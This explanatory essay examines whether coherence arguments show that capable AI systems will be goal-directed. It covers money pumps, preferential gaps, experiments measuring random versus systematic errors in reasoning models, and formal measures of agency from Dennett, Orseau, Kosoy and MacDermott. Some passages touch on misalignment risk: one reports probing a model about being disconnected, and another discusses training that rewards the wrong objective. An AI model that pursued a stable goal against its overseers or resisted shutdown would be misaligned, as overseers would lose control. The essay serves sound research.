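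The compact description is testable because it links different choices. Suppose a mouse prefers a guaranteed crumb to a 70% chance of a whole piece of cheese. If getting nothing is worth 0 and the cheese is worth 1, the crumb must be worth more than 0.7. A 50% chance of the crumb is then worth more than 0.35, so the mouse should prefer it to a 35% chance of the cheese. If it chooses the 35% chance instead, no utility function over these three outcomes fits both choices. People make similar choices in the Allais paradox, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts remarks that they insist on doing so.

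But this test requires the same outcomes to appear in more than one choice. In real life we see only one history, and by the second choice the mouse is older and may have already eaten. Ngo's objection to applying the theorem to observed behaviour starts from this problem, because the theorem is about hypothetical preferences that an agent has at a single moment.

Ngo imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are cities, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they started. If outcomes are whole journeys, the traveller may simply like round trips, and any other behaviour can be explained in the same way. Treating outcomes as states gives the theorem some content, but excludes the thousand-year book. Even then, an observer can explain away almost anything by supposing that the agent is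 indifferent or has strange beliefs. Ngo concludes that formal coherence does not help predict what real systems will do, and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that the idea is informal.

One reader suggested a compromise between states and histories: grouping together all histories that no optimisation process in our world would distinguish. Two random patterns of twitching then count as the same outcome, so no utility function can single out the pattern that a robot actually produced. This gives the claim content while still accommodating the book and the song. But someone has to decide which differences matter, much as Broome's remedies require a judgement about which distinctions can justify a preference.

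Shah accepts that expected utility maximisation isn't an empty claim about a system whose counterfactual choices we know.

### Money pumps

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of coherence arguments. One of his examples is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If they will pay a cent for each improvement, they can trade onions for mushrooms, mushrooms for pineapple, and pineapple for onions, ending up with the pizza they started with and three cents less. Economists and philosophers call this a *money pump*.

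Yudkowsky argues that strong optimisation removes such waste, so sufficiently optimised agents will look to us as if they had consistent beliefs and a utility function. He allows for exceptions, since a powerful system might result from applying a lot of computing power to a fixed algorithm that nothing has optimised in the relevant way. He gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been under strong and general optimisation pressure.

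Shah's reply to arguments like this one is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. The title originally used "imply" instead of "entail", and one reader had recommended the change because people often hear "imply" as a claim about what is likely. Shah does not object in principle to a different reason for expecting AI systems to have goals, which is that people are especially likely to build them that way.

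He uses a simple example to make the inference from coherence to danger look odd. In a deterministic world where an AI can predict everything, there is no need for lotteries, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms reduce more or less to transitivity, meaning that if the AI chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. The AI should be just as dangerous in that world as in ours, but hardly anyone would try to derive the danger from transitivity.

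A related worry is that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster. Shah points out that this, too, depends on the kind of function. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the error is almost harmless. The worry makes sense for functions that already describe goals, where the error can be about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

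Fernandez would call a system a maximiser only if it is easiest to predict as one. Shah objected that for many people the best available model of a laptop is that it wants things, yet they shouldn't conclude that it will take over the world. The reply was that the definition is meant to count mice as agents without implying that they are dangerous, and that danger increases with the power of the optimiser in the best model. That seems a fair answer about danger, but a laptop's agency would still depend, awkwardly, on how much its owner knows about computers.

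### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised the more basic objection that there are no coherence theorems. People in AI safety often cite theorems as showing that any agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the usual citations and found no theorem that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms with utility functions and is not about losses. "Dutch book" results do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

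Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. They are not indifferent, because if they were, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it by treating the lack of a preference as a tie, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar.

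A trader might exploit such a person by offering the album for the egg and dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, leaving them a dollar poorer. The person can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that if they can foresee the trades and their strict preferences are transitive, this rule never forces them to act against a preference. They can therefore avoid the loss without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

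The rule works only for an agent with a memory. The person's choice between the album and the plain egg depends on whether they once gave up the egg and the dollar. It is hard to see what the person has done wrong, though a critic who judges choices by the present options alone may call this inconsistent.

Shah thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent has a definite price for switching from any situation to any other, and no sequence of trades can pump money out of it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but observed that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. Shah and Thornley hardly disagree about completeness,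 as Shah had already argued that nothing in the mathematics forces an agent to have preferences at all.

### A force towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising something, but she argues that coherence still makes a difference because it can make some behaviour more likely without making any impossible. She also thinks a system's internal coherence matters. An observer can always invent preferences that fit a system's behaviour, but a system whose actual preferences conflict still has a reason to change.

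Suppose an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for evening access, which is less than you had for $5. The program's goal may just be to accept offers, and then it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. But if it wants you to have a gym, a better membership and more money, it has failed by those standards. Both the program and its makers then have an incentive to change how it chooses, and a rival program that wastes no money has an advantage.

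Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

She expects reform to make systems more goal-directed. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades, because a fixed price gets it what it already wanted with less waste. But she cautions that nobody knows how strong the force towards coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. For a system with nothing like preferences, the force may not exist.

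Ngo's main objection is that nobody has said what these internal preferences are. Grace suggests that a tendency to favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances would count as one, but that is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility with the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are clearly related to health and might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points. Another reader pointed out that a creature which keeps losing money to one particular pump might just learn to avoid that pump, which would be easier than putting all its preferences in order.

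Shah and Grace disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Shah agreed that a system with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to become more consistent in pursuing them. He thought the weak step was inferring that an intelligent system has any goals at all, which Grace had not meant to defend.

### Whether training supplies the missing step

Yudkowsky has since replied to Shah under the original post, and thinks the objection misses the argument entirely. One can always say that a system that trades in circles has an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades in them. But almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will give lower scores to a system that goes in circles, so training would remove such a preference. Natural selection removed such preferences from animals, which is why they mostly act as if they could rank what they want.

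A reader answered that this brings in a separate premise. The full argument must show both that outcomes matter to the system and that a highly competent system to which outcomes matter will behave in worrying ways. Shah's point was that the first premise needs its own support. The reader thinks this support exists, because companies now train AI models on long tasks and reward them for results. But that is a fact about how people build AI, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

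This answer seems right, as the ring example shows. If a trainer rewards the mouse for being at A, it will soon learn to go to A and stay there, but if the trainer rewards every move, it will learn to circle without stopping. Both cases are training by reward, and they differ only in what the trainer rewards.

The remaining disagreement was partly about words, because another participant insisted that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about how selection shapes agents. The more substantial part concerned an example from the reader who had answered Yudkowsky. The reader imagined a school class with a pretend stock market, in which none of the pupils care about finishing with money and all of them want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits available throughout the market. The response was that such pupils would quickly run out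 of money, leaving the market to whoever traded consistently. That is true if any of the pupils want the money, so the argument again depends on what the pupils care about.

### Random and systematic errors in AI models

Experiments can partly answer how coherent AI systems become as they grow more capable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into a systematic part, the squared *bias*, and a random part, the *variance*. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make mostly systematic errors. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that is random.

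Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a programming task pass a certain test, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.40. The average score of 0.6 is 0.4 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.16, and the remaining 0.24 is variance. The error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. If every attempt failed, the error-incoherence would be 0 because there would be no variance.

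Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that reason at length before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a different formula for error, based on the probabilities of the answers. Two alternative formulas gave similar results.

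The most consistent finding was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check that this wasn't only because harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, though the two halves were about equally accurate. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which one wouldn't expect from a system with a settled aim of staying on.

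The effect of size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic. If anything, their errors on the hardest questions became more random, but that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small language models to imitate an optimiser moving step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models got closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The models seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

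The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world can rarely average this way, because it would have to undo a step and try it again.

Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey by their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Some of his colleagues ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the judges disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein admits that a clever creature's behaviour may look incoherent simply because it is harder to understand.

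The paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. The experiments support this for models like those tested. They are weaker evidence about whether capable systems become less goal-directed, because error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, regardless of how much error there is. In the programming example, it always equals the pass rate. When a model's pass rate improves from 60% to 90%, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09 and it is more reliable in the ordinary sense. (This can't explain the finding about longer reasoning, since accuracy hardly differed between the halves.) Similarly, a chess program that loses only through an occasional random slip has more incoherent errors than one that falls into the same trap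 every game, but it is the better example of a system trying to win.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the authors believe training had not aimed the models at anything else. But where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect more capable models to make fewer random errors and follow the training objective more closely, so more of the remaining error would come from the difference between that objective and what people wanted.

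## Agents as systems whose behaviour a goal describes briefly

Anyone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict its next move fairly well without knowing anything about its code. There may be dozens of legal moves, but usually only about half a dozen have any merit, and a good program will play one of those. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives this estimate and tests whether something has beliefs and goals by whether it can be predicted this way.

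Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. We normally take the *design stance* towards an alarm clock, assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do, and we needn't know whether it runs on a battery or a spring. To predict what it will do when filled with liquid helium, we have to take the *physical stance* and work from its materials and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we ignore both design and materials. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

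Dennett himself raises the difficulty that we could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a perfectly rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett disqualifies it because we gain nothing from the prediction. We already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same reasoning rules out the rock on the riverbed.

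A thermostat only just counts as an agent under this definition. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but an engineer can predict its behaviour just as well without those words, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it more ways to detect the temperature and more ways to respond, such as buying fuel and checking for draughts, it becomes harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything except the warmth of a room. Dennett thinks there is no particular moment at which such a device starts to have real beliefs.

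Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests the stricter condition that a goal must group together activities that physiology does not. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by many different sights and smells. These activities share the goal of getting food, but physiology probably won't reveal anything that they all have in common and the animal's other activities lack. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so it has no varied activities for a goal to group.

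### How much a goal saves

"Gains us nothing" is rather vague, and Dennett gave a more exact test in *Real Patterns* (1991), using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Any such picture can be sent dot by dot in 900 bits. A picture of five black bars can be sent in fewer, as "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the dots that don't fit. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots add about 90 bits, and the message is still far shorter than 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. A goal can be a pattern of this kind, where the system's mistakes correspond to the wrong dots.

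The indicator function fails this test as a goal. Suppose the robot with the coin-tossed policy twitches ten times, and a lamp shows red or green after each of the first nine twitches. The policy needs one entry for the first twitch, two for the second, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, or 1,023 in all, even if we leave out histories that the robot never produces. Coin tosses have no pattern, so writing the policy down takes about 1,023 bits. The indicator function assigns 1 to exactly the actions the policy chooses, so anyone who has the function can read the policy off it. The function therefore can't be much shorter than the policy.

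The usual measure of length here is *description complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. One short fixed program turns any policy into its indicator function and another turns it back, so the two always have about the same complexity. A goal such as "get the cheese", however, can replace a long list of turns in a maze.

The goal must also be short compared with the policy. A rock doesn't meet this condition. Its indicator function, "1 for staying put", is about as short as a function can be, but the policy "stay put" is at least as short.

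### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer sees what a system receives and what it does, and considers two hypotheses. If the system is a *device*, it follows some rule from inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it pursues some goal, more or less well. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the same average over all the goals. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

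P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averages are weighted. In the most general version, a device whose program is ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, and goals can be weighted in the same way. The agents can be imperfect, taking one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε.

Orseau and colleagues try the idea informally on three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so the thermostat is a borderline case. For a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without search. Described as a device,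 the network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a lookup table that copies an expert counts as an agent, since only its behaviour matters.

If only program length counts, the advantage of the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis is limited. One possible device is a program containing a planner, which turns any goal into a policy, together with one particular goal. It behaves exactly like an agent with that goal, and its description is longer only by the length of the planner. The advantage of the agent hypothesis therefore cannot exceed that length, however complicated the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that also penalises devices for slow computation, including the computation needed for planning. But agents are not penalised for planning, so everything may then look like an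 agent. To compensate, they propose giving more weight to the length of the goal, for example by counting each bit twice. This would help against the indicator function, though the factor of two does not follow from the theory.

The experiments avoid these difficulties by using small, fixed sets of devices and goals. A triangle moves about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on what is in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The results below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

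| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

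The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue one favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is so hard to reach that reaching it is stronger evidence for an agent than the detours are against one. The run that changes balloons counts as an agent's behaviour only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals in that run. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scores 92.14, and the evidence favours the device hypothesis.

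The random triangle is classified as a device with probability 0.92. A description that gave each of the four moves a probability of ¼ at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. Neither hypothesis describes the triangle well, and it is classified as a device mostly because the agent hypothesis fits even worse.

These verdicts are sensible, but they depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Only balloons could count as goals, which ruled out "run in circles" and "keep away from walls". The researchers also built a map of the grid and the best routes into the agent hypothesis, whereas the device hypothesis started with no information about how the triangle would react in any of the 24 situations. The experiments show that the method can separate agents from devices once someone has chosen which goals to consider.

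### Goals that are harder to achieve than to state

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy wanted a definition that would do without such a list. It allows any utility function U and any prior ζ, meaning the beliefs about the environment that we ascribe to the system, but charges for both. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g, where g is positive, if for some U and ζ, every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π satisfies

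C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

C is a measure of complexity and D(ζ) is a penalty for strange beliefs. Any policy that does as well as π must be at least g bits more complex than a description of the goal and the beliefs. The goal is free to vary because, as *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out, it would be a mistake to call a machine that maximises paperclips unintelligent because it makes few staples.

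The contrived utility function now gets nowhere. One of the policies that do at least as well as π is π itself, so for any U and ζ we choose,

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ).

If U is the indicator function for π, then C(U) is about the same as C(π), and g is close to 0. One reader objected that this construction represents every policy as optimal with hardly any overhead. Kosoy replied that the overhead has to be well below zero, with a goal much simpler than the policy it explains.

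At first Kosoy thought that, under plain description complexity, a goal could never be much simpler than the policy. "The best policy for U and ζ" itself describes a policy, and it is hardly longer than the descriptions of U and ζ together. Some policy that does at least as well as π would then always be about as simple as the goal and the beliefs together, so g could never be much above 0.

"The best policy for U and ζ" is quick to write down but may take forever to work out, so Kosoy also counted the computing required. In this version, C combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare the policy beforehand and to run it. Each has a weight, which may be zero. The times enter as logarithms, so a search through all strings of n bits, which takes about 2^n steps, adds roughly as much to C as storing n bits.

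Suppose a chess program's goal is the best possible result against a perfect opponent, and a program's complexity is its length in bits plus one bit for each doubling of its running time. Chess has very roughly 2^150 possible positions, so an exhaustive search would add about 150 bits to the length of the rules. No program can do better against a perfect opponent than exhaustive search, so 150 is also about the most that any chess program can score for this goal. A weak program scores less because a less complex search does just as well. The definition therefore combines whether a system has a goal with how well it pursues it, so a beginner who tries desperately hard to win gets a low score.

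A thermostat can't have a high g, whatever goal we choose, because g can never exceed C(π) and the thermostat's whole policy fits on one line. The same limit applies to a rock, and to a robot that twitches according to a simple random number generator.

Kosoy later found that a version that ignores computing resources also works. No program can compute the universal prior that AIXI uses, so under that prior "the best policy for U" may describe a policy that no program can carry out, and the argument that g must stay near 0 fails. If no computable policy does as well as π, then g is infinite and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed. For the chess program's goal, g is close to 0, because exhaustive search is a short program and, when running time is ignored, playing perfectly is hardly more complex than stating the rules.

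The penalty on beliefs is the weakest part of the definition. Kosoy sets D(ζ) equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), the average of log(ζ₀/ζ) under a universal prior ζ₀. It is large when ζ assigns very little probability to environments that are likely under ζ₀, and Kosoy expected it to stop anyone from building a policy into the prior. But it doesn't grow with the complexity of an environment that someone adds to ζ.

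Suppose the robot with the 1,023 coin tosses wants to hear a bell. We ascribe to it the belief that the lamp's colours are random and that the bell rings after every twitch until the robot departs from its policy, and never after that. Its prior ζ also gives the universal prior ζ₀ a probability of 2^−14, about 1 in 16,000, so ζ is never less than 2^−14 times ζ₀ and the penalty is at most 14 bits. Any departure from the policy loses at least about 0.002 expected rings and could gain at most 0.0006. Every policy that does as well must therefore reproduce all 1,023 tosses, and g comes out close to 1,000. This is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior again. If the definition penalised the full length of the prior's description, as it already does for the utility function, g would fall back to about 0.

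### Beliefs that have to stay consistent

Another way to restrict what an observer may ascribe is to require the ascriptions to be consistent over time. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) first ask how much an observer taking the intentional stance may ascribe when a goal can be any length. They combine goal and beliefs in a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and may, at any step, produce a success signal that the system can't see. An observer may ascribe a teleo-environment to a system if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

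On these terms every system has some permissible goal, even if it is a trivial one, such as a success that is certain whatever happens. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. Their proof relies on punishing any departure from the policy, much as Leike and Hutter's hell does. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour in the way Orseau and colleagues assume. The doubt is fair if every goal counts equally, but Orseau and colleagues give less weight to goals with long descriptions, and the theorem doesn't address that weighting. McGregor and colleagues regard their own framework's inability to rank one ascription above another as a crucial gap.

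Their results about time are less familiar. Suppose an agent gets no extra benefit from succeeding more than once. It succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9, which takes it to environment X, and otherwise ends up in Y. It can't tell which it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent should believe it is probably in X, which suggests A. But the optimal agent chooses B, because B guarantees at least one success, while A leaves a 0.1 chance of never succeeding. If we keep this description of the environment, we must suppose that the agent updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, even though it probably has. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. Alternatively, we can ascribe to the agent a slightly different environment, in which success can happen only once,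 and then ordinary updating works.

If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after any possible history is optimal for the updated teleo-environment. So the requirement limits how an observer may update the goals and beliefs they ascribe to a system, but every system can meet it. Systems with limited abilities, however, can fail it. For example, a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail, but tossing a coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. This random policy is uniquely optimal among those available, yet no ascription of goals and beliefs that updates by value-laden filtering fits it.

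Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply the consistency requirement to what happens inside a system. A POMDP is a Markov decision process with a hidden state. An interpretation assigns each internal state of a machine a belief, which gives a probability for each hidden state. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input. The machine's action in every internal state must also be optimal for the POMDP given that state's belief.

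One example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes one action if m is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. Suppose m is 0, which represents certainty that the hidden state is 2, so the machine takes the first action. In the POMDP ascribed to the machine, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a certain signal has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If the signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's update rule also moves m from 0 to 0.25. For the interpretation to hold, the update rule must agree with Bayes' rule for every value of m and every signal.

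Biehl and Virgo's test differs from Dennett's. They assume that we already know how the machine works, and they don't ask whether the intentional stance predicts better than the physical one. The beliefs attributed to the machine also don't have to be true. For example, a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which it influences the world.

A rock also passes this test. We can treat it as a machine with one internal state and assign to that state the belief that the world has only one state, in which staying put is the best action. Bayes' rule never changes this belief, and the rock always acts optimally. But the test is very strict about any particular goal, because it requires exact updating. A mouse that remembers roughly where it smelled cheese would fail it under the interpretation that most people have in mind. Consistency is useful for rejecting bad interpretations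 of a given system, but separating mice from rocks also requires something like brevity.

### Short in which language, and for whom

Description length depends on the language of the description. For any two programming languages, the shortest descriptions of an object differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. This difference hardly matters for a system with millions of bits of behaviour, but it can determine whether a system with only a few bits counts as an agent. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a thermostat's rule and 22 to describe its goal, and both descriptions predict its behaviour equally well. With the weights Orseau and colleagues use, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.2, but it would be 0.8 in a language where the two lengths were swapped.

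One could cheat further by inventing a language that gives one chosen policy or goal a one-letter name. Dennett considers this trick for his pictures. The name "F" is very short, but a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs names of 900 bits. So no language can make everything short, but a language can still favour a few things, and Kosoy accepts that g is fixed only up to a constant. The choice of language can therefore change whether a thermostat counts as an agent, but not whether a chess program or a person does, and that may be as it should be.

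Simple agents are harder to classify this way. The mouse on the ice is the clearest agent among the usual examples, but its policy is "go right", and no goal is much shorter than that. If we include what the mouse would do in every possible maze, its policy becomes very long, and "find the cheese" is a much shorter description. A goal still wouldn't shorten the description of the rock, because "stay put" covers every maze. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on how much hypothetical behaviour we include, and a creature that could only ever do one simple thing for the sake of a goal would still look like a device.

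Whether a goal describes a system briefly might also depend on who is describing it. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict people particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. The Martians wouldn't need to ascribe goals to people, which raises the question of whether people have any. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works when they do is an objective matter.

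That answer establishes that the pattern exists, but not that it is the only one. Dennett describes two people betting on the same noisy data, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both get rich, and he sees no need to decide which pattern is right. Similarly, two different goals might fit a person's behaviour equally well, and a preference for simplicity doesn't settle which goal the person has.

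The Martian example also raises the difficulty about planners again. Describing a chess program by its goal saves an observer with unlimited computing power at most the length of a planner, but it saves us a calculation we could never finish. How much shorter a goal makes the description therefore depends on how computation is weighed against length, and neither Orseau and colleagues nor Kosoy derive that weighting from the system itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead leaves length out and measures only how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising a given utility function predicts its decisions.

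## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

To test whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour, we need to know what a system with that goal would do. This depends partly on competence, since a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt therefore derive a range of predictions from each goal, one for every level of competence, and use whichever best fits the behaviour. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. A policy's *entropy* is its randomness, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action in the same situation and highest if it takes every available action equally often.

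### From a goal to a score

We start by choosing a decision that the system makes and a utility function that it might be optimising. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, we find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This policy is as competent as we require and otherwise as unpredictable as possible, so it assumes nothing about the system except how well it serves the goal. We then ask which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and how much better it predicts than a uniform guess:

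score = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(a | o) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here q is one of the most random policies, a is the action the system takes, o is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and moves one way or the other. There is no ice. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Another way to reach 0.6 is to go to the cheese every time it is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. The most random way is to go towards it with probability 0.8 on either side, which is what our mouse does. This policy gives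 the mouse's moves an average log probability of

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best policy predicts every move with certainty and the score is 0.69 nats.

The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19. It is easier to predict than the other mouse, but its preference for the right has nothing to do with cheese, so that preference doesn't raise the score for the cheese hypothesis. A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for cheese, even though we could predict every move it makes.

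MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.69 nats per move, the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy double with each move, so ten moves multiply them by about a thousand. At 0.19 nats, ten moves typically multiply them by only about 7. Behaviour in larger problems can provide more evidence, so scores from different problems aren't directly comparable.

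In a Markov decision process, the most random policies differ only in a number β, the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is uniform, and as β grows, better actions become more likely. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The best β for the mouse is ln 2, which makes it four times as likely to approach the cheese as to leave it. An algorithm can find this value by raising β when the real mouse gets more utility than the model mouse and lowering it when the real mouse gets less. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one.

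### Three properties and an awkward consequence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except 0, doesn't change the score. The older technique they adapted from inverse reinforcement learning lacks this property because it fixes β at 1. Under that technique, doubling the utilities makes a mouse that always goes to the cheese seem more strongly directed towards it.

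They also prove that the score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum. A robot that twitches uniformly at random therefore scores 0 for every utility function, whereas the standard definition counts it as maximising a constant utility function. The rock and the bottle cap also score 0 if we accept that each has only one available action, because ln 1 = 0.

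The third result is that a system scores 0 for any utility function whose value it cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one, so the goal predicts the system's behaviour no better than a uniform guess.

The awkward consequence arises because the rule about multiplying allows negative numbers. Multiplying the mouse's utility function by −1 turns a taste for cheese into a distaste for it but doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as a mouse that always gets it. The score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and an accident is unlikely in both cases. The paper suggests that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative when a system does worse than random.

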